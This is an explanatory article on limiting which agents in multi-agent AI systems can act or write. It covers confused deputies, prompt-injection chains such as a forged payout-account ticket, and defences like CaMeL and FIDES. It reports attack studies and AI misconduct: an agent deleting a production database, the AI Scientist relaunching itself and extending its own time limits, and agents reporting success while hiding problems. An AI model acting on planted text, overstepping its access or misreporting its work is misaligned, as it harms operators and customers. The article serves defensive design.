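# Limiting which AI agents may act or write in multi-agent systems

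## What is a write scope, and what does it mean to quarantine one?

An AI agent's write scope is everything it can change. Quarantining the agent means keeping that scope empty or narrow, because its role calls for no changes, because it has read something an outsider may have written, or because someone suspects that it has gone wrong. This practice, called write quarantine, matters most in systems that combine several agents, where one reads customer emails, another plans the work, and others move money or edit shared files. Engineers have restricted ordinary software in similar ways for decades, and they now do the same to language models under many names, none of them standard.

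### Agents and the text that passes between them

After crowdsourcing 211 definitions of "agent", the software developer Willison (2025) settled on a short one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A large language model (LLM) produces only text. Some of that text is tool calls, each of which names a function and gives the values to run it with, such as "issue refund" with an amount and an order number. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, runs the function and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from at every step. The model then produces its next call, and the loop continues until it meets a stopping condition.

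In the usual design, an agent's context only grows. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that a value the agent read early on remains a premise for every later step, even after the actual value has changed. A sentence planted by an attacker stays in the context too. *CoAgent* also treats the tool call as the only channel through which an agent observes or changes anything outside its context. This makes control feasible because code on that channel can refuse a call, whatever the model has produced. Code that every action must pass through, and that can refuse it, is called an enforcement point.

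A multi-agent system links several such loops, usually through an agent framework, a software library for connecting agents to tools and to each other. One agent may set another's goal. Some systems create new sub-agents on their own, as six national cyber agencies note in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Agents communicate in text. The harness copies one agent's output into the next agent's context as a message, a tool result or a file, alongside the operator's instructions. The receiving model cannot reliably distinguish the first agent's conclusions from text that agent copied out of a stranger's email. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) therefore lists a handoff from another agent, along with web pages and support tickets, among the routes by which an attacker's text can arrive.

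Suppose a company handles refunds with four agents. Only one of them, the Payer, has access to money. It can issue refunds and change payout accounts, which are the bank accounts where the company sends what it owes.

| Agent | What it reads | What its own tools can change |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Customer tickets | Nothing |
| Planner | The Reader's summaries, the case record | Nothing |
| Payer | The Planner's tasks, the case record | Refunds and payout accounts |
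| Scribe | Reports from the other three | The shared case record |

### Reads, overwrites and additions

A write, unlike a read, changes the world. A side effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent's own context, such as to a bank balance or somebody's inbox. Shared state is any file, database, live system or memory that more than one agent reads or writes, such as the refund team's case record.

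Lyu and colleagues divide writes into two classes. A blind write sets a value regardless of what was there before, as when an agent overwrites a configuration setting or deletes an entry. A read-modify-write builds on what was there, as when an agent appends a line to a list or creates a new record under the next free number. If the Payer sets a payout account to the same number twice, the second call changes nothing. If it issues a $40 refund twice, the customer gets $80. Engineers call an operation idempotent if it is safe to repeat. This property matters because networks fail. When a harness sends a refund and gets no response, it cannot determine whether the money was sent, and the natural next step is to retry.

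An operation that is safe to repeat can still be dangerous. Changing the payout account is the idempotent operation of the two, but it is much more dangerous because every later payment goes to the new account. An overwrite also destroys the old value unless something has kept a copy, while an addition at least leaves the earlier entries in place.

Even the line between reading and writing is blurry, because reading can also send information out. An agent that fetches a web page sends the page's owner the full address it requested, which can contain a customer's account number. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has a label for tools that reach outside parties. Three more labels mark whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive or merely additive, and whether it is idempotent, meaning that repeating the same call has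 no further effect. A tool with no labels is treated as the worst case on all four. But the labels are hints written by the tool's supplier, who can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The maintainers acknowledge this openly and recommend network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed environment, for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### Undoing a write

Some writes have a clean inverse. In the system that Lyu and colleagues built, every tool must register an inverse before it writes. For example, the inverse of applying a new configuration to a server cluster is to reapply the old one. More often the best available remedy is a compensating action, a later action that reverses the effect of an earlier one, such as a refund for a charge. A compensating action does not fully restore the earlier state. The customer still saw the charge, and perhaps missed a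 rent payment because of it. Some effects cannot be reversed even this far, such as a recipient having read an email, for which the company can only apologise.

Writes also become harder to reverse over time. Restoring the Payer's old payout account takes one call, but recovering the payments that went to the wrong account in the meantime may require going to court. With many live systems, nobody can test a write on a copy or hold it back for review, and Lyu and colleagues stress that a write to such a system takes effect the moment it executes. Checking a write beforehand is therefore much more useful than checking it afterward.

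### Tools on the menu, permission and authority

People often confuse which tools are available to an agent, what it has permission to do with them, and what it can ultimately cause.

Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes capability gating from per-call authorization. Capability gating decides which tools an agent is offered. Per-call authorization decides whether a particular call may run with these values, for this user, in this session. The Payer is offered the payout tool, but that doesn't determine whether it may enter a particular account number. A format check can't determine this either, because an attacker's account number is as well formed as anyone else's. A permission also needs a holder. In their 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call this holder the principal and treat it as the unit of accountability. In an agent system, the principal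 may be a person or an agent, and that determines whose name goes in the log.

An agent's authority is everything it can bring about, and no settings page lists it. *Patterns of Safe Collaboration* (Spiessens, 2007) gives a small example. Alice has permission to draw on a screen and Bob doesn't, but Alice carries out Bob's instructions, so Bob can change the screen too. The same thing can happen in the refund team. The Reader and the Planner have no write tools, but if the Planner believes the Reader's summaries and the Payer carries out the Planner's tasks, a sentence in a summary can lead the Payer to move money. Because authority is what matters, the Reader's write scope includes the company's bank account, even though it is empty on paper.

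Spiessens also shows how to reduce authority without taking a tool away. A small trusted program sits between Alice and the screen and crops whatever she draws to her own area. Similarly, a program between the Payer and the bank could accept only account numbers that somebody has verified.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Untrusted content is any text that an outsider could have written or altered, such as a customer ticket. Prompt injection is an attack in which untrusted content contains instructions that the model follows. Mellafe Zuvic writes that the attacker "controls content, not code".

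Suppose a ticket contains a complaint about a late parcel, followed by a statement that the payout account has changed and all payments should go to a new number. The Reader includes the new number in its summary. The Planner turns the summary into a task, the Payer makes the change, and the Scribe enters the new number in the case record, where it will look like an established fact next week. No one has broken into the system, and each agent has done its job on the text it was given.

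The pattern is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

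According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not specify which to use for a given write. A confused deputy is a component with legitimate authority that is induced to misuse it by someone who lacks that authority. Tymshare first added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder's right to use the object they name. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, but cannot give it one for the billing file without already holding one.

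In agent systems, the equivalent is a capability token, a credential that names the actions its holder may take. Tokens usually follow the principle of attenuation, which means a holder can pass on no more authority than it has. Tokens keep authorities separate, but they don't determine which one the holder uses. Hardy's compiler wrote wherever its code and its user directed, whereas a model with two tokens chooses between them based on everything it has read, so a misleading sentence can make it choose badly.

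Confused deputies are also hard to spot afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because the trusted agent performed every action in it.

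### Older security ideas

*Least privilege* is the principle that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. It is the best known of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. Spiessens prefers the stricter phrase "least authority", arguing that people tend to trim permissions and forget the indirect routes. Under least privilege, the refund team's Payer probably should not hold both the refund tool and the tool for changing payout accounts, because refunds happen all day and payout account changes are rare.

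*Complete mediation*, from the same list, requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. The cyber agencies describe the same fault in a support agent that relies on approvals stored from start-up. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling add-on uses those approvals to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents for billing and refunds. A related principle, *fail-safe defaults*, is to refuse access unless a rule grants it.

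*Integrity levels* come from Kenneth Biba's work on military computers in the 1970s, which aimed to protect data from corruption rather than keep it secret. Every program and every piece of data gets a level. In the strict version, a program may not read anything below its own level or write to anything above it. In a more permissive version, it may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, and it can no longer change anything higher. It was clear from the start that a program could lose access to files it needs this way and regain it only by restarting. Integrity labels apply the same idea to AI agents by marking whether untrusted content could have influenced a piece of data.

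*Separation of duty* comes from bookkeeping. David Clark and David Wilson argued in 1987 that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy, and that they guard against both by dividing a sensitive transaction among several people, so that the clerk who orders the goods does not also approve the invoice. Saltzer and Schroeder's list includes a similar idea, a lock that needs two keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. With agents, the difficulty is keeping the two checks independent. If the Planner and a second, approving agent both work from the Reader's summary, and perhaps run on the same underlying model, one well-written ticket may mislead both.

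### Three forms of write quarantine

A standing quarantine is set by an agent's role, so the Reader never gets a write tool, whatever the ticket. A designer makes the decision once, and anyone can verify it by checking the Reader's tool menu. The weakness of this approach, as in Spiessens's example, is that an agent with no tools can still act through agents that have them, to the extent that they follow what it says.

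In triggered quarantine, an agent starts with write authority and loses it once untrusted content enters its context, much as a program's level drops in the permissive version of Biba's model. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol describe a mild variant, in which the software that runs the agent treats the session as tainted after a risky read and requires stricter approvals afterward. They call it "a defense at the host layer, not inside the model", so it does not depend on the model noticing the attack. Triggered quarantine also hinders legitimate work. If the Payer opened tickets itself, it would lose the power to pay at the first one, even though most tickets are genuine.

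Quarantine on suspicion withdraws authority from an agent that is already running, after an alert, an odd call or an operator's concern. Saltzer and Schroeder described the difficulty in 1975 for people using files. Letting a user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may cause serious disruption. An agent can be halfway through a task, having sent a refund but not yet recorded it. The other agents also keep what it has already told them. If an operator notices the redirected payouts and cuts off the Payer, the next payment stops, but the case record still lists the attacker's account as the right one, and a replacement Payer will read it.

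## What goes wrong when any agent can act?

The refund team's redirected payouts are invented, but researchers have caused much the same chain of events in working systems. Such hijacking is one of three reasons to limit which agents can act. The second is that agents also destroy things by mistake, without any attacker. The third is that each added agent with full authority is another place where a single failure is enough to cause harm.

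### Hijacking through another agent

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested three open-source agent frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, close to their default settings. The systems divided the work among agents that browsed the web, read files or ran code. Most also had an orchestrator, an agent that decides which of the others acts next. The user asked for something harmless, such as the contents of a web page, and the page contained text planted by an attacker. An attack succeeded if the system ran the attacker's program, or tried to when the experimenters had set the code-running agent to record the attempt and stop. They varied the model, the wording of the request and the form of the planted text, and ran every combination ten times.

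Averaged over models, the malicious page succeeded in 45 to 64 percent of runs, depending on the framework and the orchestrator. Success rates for individual models ranged from 2 to 100 percent. Prompt injections taken from earlier research, which give the model orders, almost never worked on the same systems. The new attack text instead resembled the operational messages that agents exchange to coordinate their work, so the agent that read the page passed it on, and the orchestrator treated it as news about the task from one of its own agents. Triedman and colleagues recognise this as Hardy's confused deputy problem.

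A model's refusals gave little protection. When a user openly asked them to run such a program, systems built on GPT-4o refused 72 percent of the time and never complied. When the request came through the web page, systems built on the same model ran the program in 58 to 90 percent of runs. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings into the malicious code but reported only success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code.

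Those models date from 2024. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested models of similar age in a six-agent system for analysing financial filings. They attacked it along 14 routes, with 50 planted texts per route. Instructions that travelled in messages between agents succeeded 31 percent of the time. This figure is pessimistic because they report the highest rate among three models and rewrote texts that failed in early rounds. More usefully, they also tested giving each agent access only to the tools for its role and enforcing this limit outside the model. Instructions in messages between agents still succeeded 31 percent of the time, but no compromised agent in their tests managed to use a tool outside its role.

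Newer models are much better at ignoring orders hidden in documents, but they can still believe false documents. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 as its main model and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent had to answer a two-option question from a folder of files where the experimenters had planted forged records. The folder still held the genuine record, and the forgeries in the table below had two flaws that a careful reader could notice. A strong model either read the files itself or had to delegate the reading to a sub-agent, which was either a cheaper model or one as strong as itself.

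| Product and forgery | Strong model reads alone | Delegates to an equal | Delegates to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert's note | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 0 | 75 |
| Codex, false expert's note | 0 | 1 | 44 |
| Codex, several forgeries combined | 99 | not tested | 122 |
| Codex, false correction notice | 172 | not tested | 180 |

*Wrong answers in 180 runs.*

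In the top three rows, a strong model is nearly immune when it reads the files itself but becomes vulnerable when a weaker model reads them for it. The bottom two rows show that this happens only with forgeries the strong model would have caught, because Codex's orchestrator often fell for the others on its own. In Claude Code, Wang and Mannby could also read the reports that sub-agents sent back. With the combined forgeries, the strong model noted the missing provenance in all 180 runs when it opened the files itself, but the weaker sub-agent's report mentioned it in only 96. When the report left it out, the orchestrator had to judge the forged claim without that warning sign.

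Explicit instructions failed in every case tested. The forgeries that worked looked like records and contained no requests. The experiment measured wrong answers, not side effects, so it does not show money being sent. But a Payer that accepts a forged payout record needs no further instruction to send money to the destination in that record.

Hijacks do not always spread. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), attempts to extract a secret from agents in a group chat succeeded between 0 and 40 percent of the time, depending on the prompt and the scenario. In one case, an agent gave the secret away and the other two did not repeat it. In a second system, where a root agent coordinated sub-agents, two prompts failed in all five runs each, though one of them worked in three out of five runs when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times. These tests are small, and leaking a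 secret differs from carrying out an action, but they suggest that the 45 to 64 percent figure may not hold for all multi-agent systems.

### Mistakes without an attacker

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its task involved a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours, during which rental businesses lost access to bookings and customer records.

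Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a delete command that nobody had asked for. The token covered everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that this choice was not obvious when creating a token. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

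Railway restored PocketOS's data, apparently in full, after early accounts had wrongly suggested that it was unrecoverable. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had written that three months of reservations were gone and that the agent had also deleted the backups. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, Railway's first messages suggested that it could recover neither the database nor any backup. By Abdelwahab's account, the backups had only looked unavailable in the interface.

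Crane said the agent had a rule against running destructive commands without the user's approval. That rule was text in the model's context, so it could make a deletion less likely but could not block one. No enforcement point checked whether a staging task should be allowed to delete a production database. The agent's job was narrow, but a file that happened to be on the machine gave it authority over the whole account.

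A television case from October 2026 is much weaker evidence. The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated the story in English. The broadcaster, TV4, denies it. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but the season has to be edited again and will now air in 2027. Unless someone produces better evidence, the case should not be counted as an agent's mistake. It still illustrates why Saltzer and Schroeder applied least privilege to people as well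 as programs, since a person with the right permissions can also lose a season of television.

PocketOS and the television story as first told each involved one agent, so extending the lesson to systems of many agents is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A delete command does the same damage whichever agent sends it. Errors can also spread between agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes cascading failures in which other agents pick up and reinforce one agent's mistake. Agents can also overwrite one another's work even when each is right. Direct evidence is scarce. In July 2025 Reid and colleagues noted that there was little data on real-world failures of agent systems, and they expected companies to keep such failures quiet to protect their reputations.

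### More agents, more places to fail

Suppose every agent in a system can do everything, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of going badly wrong in a given week. The chance of a serious incident that week is 1 percent with one agent, about 10 percent with ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and about 39 percent with fifty. If only one of the fifty can act, the direct risk drops to 1 percent, although the other 49 can still mislead it.

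The numbers are illustrative, and the assumption of independence is wrong because many agents run on the same underlying model. Agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs, which Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. This makes a week with at least one failure rarer than the formula implies, but in such a week several agents fail together, possibly including the one assigned to check the others.

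In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), an orchestrator sent one agent to collect advice from a web page that contained a planted instruction to delete a file, and a second agent, running the same model, to verify the result. The first agent deleted the file. The verifier fetched the page itself, confirmed its title, headings and topics, and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator accepted both responses, and its final answer did not mention the missing file. This was a single run, in a scenario that already assumed one sub-agent would pursue the planted goal. But it shows how a second agent added for safety creates another way to lose the file if it has the tools to delete it, even though checking headings requires only read access.

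The chance of failure also differs greatly between models. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a measurement of 27 models with access to tools. The models read text from an attacker that presented a dangerous action as a necessary step in the user's own task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorized action in 60.3 percent of trials, and the 15 flagship models did so in 18.9 percent.

These figures count attempts, not breaches, because the experiments ran in a sandbox from which no real secret could leave. Whether an attempt would have moved real money depends on the code between the model and the bank, which in turn depends on the agent framework and whoever configured it. Results also varied widely around the averages. Among the cheaper models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted the action in 98 percent of trials, while the flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but both groups had high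 outliers. Neither average has a confidence interval. "Cheaper" refers to a model's price and its suitability for heavy traffic, and nobody surveyed which models companies put in charge of payments.

Even so, the gap matters for system design. Designers tend to have cheap models read hundreds of tickets or web pages, because these models can cost a tenth as much per token (the unit of text by which suppliers charge), according to Wang and Mannby. The models most likely to attempt an unauthorized action may therefore be reading most of the untrusted content. If the refund team ran its Reader on such a model and gave every agent the payout tool, the safety of the company's money would depend largely on that model not attempting an unauthorized payout.

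### Controlling what an agent can do

Reid and colleagues take their main principle from how organisations manage people. A company allows only certain staff to authorise large payments and reserves some decisions for the board, without trying to control how a financial analyst thinks. The equivalent for agents is to control what an agent can do rather than what it thinks, by confining it to a sandbox, requiring approvals and restricting its tools. Their example is an agent that cannot transfer money without a human's approval.

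The principle suits agents because hijacking and honest mistakes both end in a tool call. Mellafe Zuvic extends the point to models tampered with during training. Finding a hidden trigger in a model's weights is an unsolved research problem, but a check on payout accounts rejects an unverified account number whether the cause was a trigger, a malicious ticket or an honest mistake.

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with employees is imperfect. An agent is not accountable for what it does, so the threat of dismissal, which helps restrain employees, is missing. That seems a reason to rely more heavily on hard limits. But those limits reduce the autonomy that makes agents worth having, and tight enough restrictions would leave a company with an expensive system that does little more than fill in forms.

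It is also hard to know in advance what to restrict. Reid and colleagues cite The AI Scientist, an agent built to carry out research and write papers, which its developers ran with little sandboxing. In one run it wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person intervened. In another it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of speeding them up. Problems like these are easier to spot in testing than to predict at the design stage. This favours refusing actions by default over listing forbidden ones, since somebody has to think of an action before it can be listed. It is also why Reid and colleagues present limits as a complement to human oversight and monitoring, not a replacement.

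### Would better models remove the need for limits?

Better models could plausibly reduce the need to limit which agents can act. Flagship models attempted far fewer unauthorized actions than cheap ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted none. In Wang and Mannby's experiments, strong models resisted planted instructions, and delegating to an equally strong sub-agent added almost no errors. If that trend continues, a company might do better to pay for good models for every agent than to build elaborate controls around weak ones.

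Paying for better models does reduce the risk, but a low rate of attempts measures only how often something goes wrong, not how bad it is when it does. Suppose a Payer falls for one malicious ticket in a thousand. An attacker who sends a thousand tickets has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent, and tickets cost almost nothing to send. If the Payer can move the whole balance, one success may cost the company all of it. If code outside the model caps refunds at $5,000 a day, the company can lose at most $5,000 a day through refunds, whichever model it uses.

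Measured failure rates are also less reliable than they look. Wang and Mannby calculate that zero failures in 180 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 2 percent. The rate also depends on the attack as well as the model, so testing only a crude attack can make a system look nearly safe. In tests that Mellafe Zuvic reports, Mistral Large attempted the unauthorized action in 2.7 percent of trials when the attacker's text was crude, and in 45.9 percent when the text presented the same action as part of the user's task.

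More capable models are not always safer. In tests by Triedman and colleagues, attempts to steal user data succeeded more often on average with GPT-4o as orchestrator than with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They think this is probably because GPT-4o carried out the attack's several steps more reliably. The PocketOS agent also ran on a model that Farrant describes as one of the most capable for programming.

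Limits are not a cure, as Mellafe Zuvic stresses about the control proposed in the same paper. A hijacked Payer can still do anything its limits allow, including sending small refunds to the wrong people until it reaches the cap. Agents without write tools can still produce false text for people to act on. The wrong answers that Wang and Mannby recorded would have been the same if no agent had been able to change files.

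## How can agents that read untrusted text be kept from acting on it?

In the refund team, agents passed along the text of a stranger's ticket until it reached an agent with access to the company's money. A designer can prevent this by keeping outsiders' text away from every model that has tools. Alternatively, the system can record where each piece of text came from and refuse certain actions once an outsider could have influenced them. The main designs do some of both.

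### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and has the tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and the designer assumes it could start misbehaving at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them and stores text under variable names.

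Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model issues a command to get the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize VAR1 without receiving its contents. The controller pastes the email into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the output as VAR2 and sends the privileged model only a notice that the summary is ready. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name VAR2, and the controller replaces that name with the summary on the user's screen. An instruction planted in the email may well take over the quarantined model, but that model can only produce text, and the text never reaches a model with tools.

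The refund team has half of this design, since its Reader is quarantined but its Planner reads the Reader's summaries as text. Willison warned against such chains because a quarantined model's output remains untrusted however many models it passes through. The one exception is an answer from a fixed list of categories, which the controller can check against the list. Willison also called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes software more complicated and assistants more awkward to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model wastes the rest of the effort.

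### CaMeL turns the plan into a program

The two-model design protects the choice of action but not the details of that action. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without seeing the notes. But the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes, and a line planted there can make it return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the attacker.

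Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a system called CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program might fetch the last email, ask the quarantined model for Bob's address in it, and send a reminder to that address. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value came from. Bob's address came from an email that an outsider could have written, so the address is untrusted too. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which might, for example, let an email go to a known address automatically but require the user's approval for an unknown one.

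The privileged model writes the program without seeing any untrusted text, so an attacker cannot add a step to it. If someone has written a suitable policy for the email tool, the attacker also cannot introduce a new recipient.

Later tests show that agents complete fewer ordinary tasks with this defence. Most use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments, which testers can run with or without planted instructions. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small. Planted instructions succeeded in 2,322 of 13,935 attacked runs without CaMeL and in 20 with it. Without attacks, undefended agents completed 59.4 percent of the tasks, while CaMeL agents completed 24.9 percent and used more than three times as many tokens. In another re-run, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports no successes in 629 attacks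 and 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks completed.

Tests on small models understate how well CaMeL works, because many of these models cannot write the program it relies on. With Granite-4.2-8B, 68 percent of runs never produced a working program, compared with 3.3 percent with the largest Gemma-4 model tested. CaMeL's policy checks also cause much of the loss on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching them on halves task success.

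A simpler alternative is a filter that looks for malicious text. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences on five models. They used another model to rewrite the attack text over six rounds, based only on whether earlier versions had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard blocked all of AgentDojo's standard attacks but let through 28.0 percent of the rewritten ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. It tracks where data came from, so rewording the attack doesn't help if the policies are right. But it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models.

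### FIDES attaches labels to everything an agent reads

CaMeL fixes the plan in advance, whereas most agents decide each step after seeing the result of the last one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a system that keeps this ordinary loop and adds labels to it. Microsoft included FIDES in a release of Agent Framework, its software library for building agents, announced on May 20, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

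In Agent Framework, every piece of content carries two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is public, private or user identity, which covers credentials and personal data. When the software combines several pieces of content, the result takes the most restrictive label on each scale. Writing T for trusted, U for untrusted and ⊔ for "combined with", the integrity rule is:

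T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ T = U ⊔ U = U

Costa and colleagues give a model's output the combined label of everything the model read, because nobody can reliably tell which sentence in the context led to that output.

Labels restrict the use of sinks, the tools through which an agent changes something or sends data out. A developer can declare that a tool does not accept untrusted context, or limit how confidential the context may be. The framework checks the context's current label against these restrictions before the tool runs. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an agent sorts public bug reports, and one report contains an instruction to open a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. The agent may follow the instruction and open the file. But the file's private contents make the context private, so the framework blocks the comment tool, which accepts only public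 context. The framework also blocks the tool that edits files, because the bug report has already made the context untrusted.

Under these rules alone, the main model still reads the attacker's text. FIDES can also hide that text, and the Microsoft version does so by default. The framework puts each untrusted result in a store and shows the model only a variable name, so the context stays trusted. The agent can learn what a variable contains by sending it to a quarantined model, which has no tools, sees only its prompt and the chosen variables, and answers once. The answer is untrusted and goes into the store as well. The agent can also open the variable directly, but this makes its context untrusted.

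Costa and colleagues' version hides only the content that would change the context's label, so an email's trusted fields stay visible even when its body is hidden. Policies can be equally selective, for example by requiring a messaging tool's recipient to be trusted while allowing the message body to summarise untrusted web pages.

In mid-2026, Microsoft's documentation described FIDES as experimental, opt-in and available only for Python, with a .NET version to follow. Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a new FIDES setting on November 13, still marked "experimental". Four days later, someone uploaded two unauthorized versions of the framework's Python package that stole credentials. Microsoft (2026) had them removed and took the framework's code repository offline, and on November 25 it had no confirmed date for restoring access. Labels do not protect against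 such an attack, because malicious code inside the framework does not have to pass the framework's checks.

### The malicious ticket, with and without its label

Suppose the refund team's system uses these labels, and hiding is switched off so that the agents read one another's text. The developer has declared that the tool for changing payout accounts does not accept untrusted context. The malicious ticket then arrives.

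| Step | Label travels with the summary | Label is lost after the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reader opens the ticket | Reader's context becomes untrusted | Reader's context becomes untrusted |
| Reader sends its summary | Summary is untrusted | Summary arrives as plain text |
| Planner reads the summary | Planner's context becomes untrusted | Planner's context stays trusted |
| Planner sends the Payer a task | Task is untrusted | Task is trusted |
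| Payer calls the payout tool | The framework blocks the call | The payout account changes |

When the label survives, it doesn't matter that every model in the chain believed the ticket. When the label disappears, every later check passes.

A label can be lost without an attack, for example when a developer copies the summary into a prompt, queue or file that may not keep the label. According to Microsoft's documentation, the framework treats unlabelled tool results as untrusted by default, but treats other unlabelled content as trusted. A missing label should therefore cause a refusal if the Planner calls the Reader as a tool. If a developer pastes the summary into the Planner's instructions, however, the framework would probably treat it as the company's own words. The November release narrowed this gap by adding an optional function for labelling messages from outside sources of context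 and by treating unlabelled replayed history more cautiously. The label must also survive storage if the Scribe writes the summary to the case record.

Garby and colleagues point out that tracking guarantees nothing beyond the code it covers, and they found two leaks in CaMeL. In one, a program sets a flag and clears it only if a customer's secret balance is low. CaMeL marks the flag as secret only when the clearing step runs. If the balance is high, the step never runs, so the flag stays public and reveals that the balance is high. The other leak is in the ordinary Python code that surrounds CaMeL's interpreter and retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked a program can reveal one bit of a secret, and because CaMeL doesn't track the retries, an attacker can repeat the process until they have the whole secret.

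Systems of several agents can label the agents as well as the text. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) give fixed labels to every agent, tool and database, and record each message and tool call as a link in a graph. A policy can then forbid, for example, any path from customer tickets to the payout tool, however many agents reword the text on the way. In their tests, no attack succeeded, including confused deputy attacks between agents, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the protection. However, they chose the benchmarks themselves, and the graph helps only if every message between agents passes through the software that builds it.

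### One untrusted item can taint the whole run

The most-restrictive-wins rule has a drawback that researchers call over-tainting. After an agent reads one untrusted ticket, everything it does for the rest of the run counts as untrusted, including work unrelated to the ticket. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, comparing FIDES with an ordinary agent that reads everything directly.

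| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, labels checked | FIDES, labels checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

*Percentage of tasks completed with no attack under way.*

Averaged over the four environments, checking labels cuts an ordinary agent's success rate from 84 to 42 percent. Hiding untrusted text in variables, as FIDES does, raises it to 50 percent. Travel is the exception because many of its tools may run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaks, so the checks don't hurt the ordinary agent there. FIDES does worse on these tasks because GPT-4o uses variables clumsily. With a better planner, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks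 grew from 8 points to 16. Both models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

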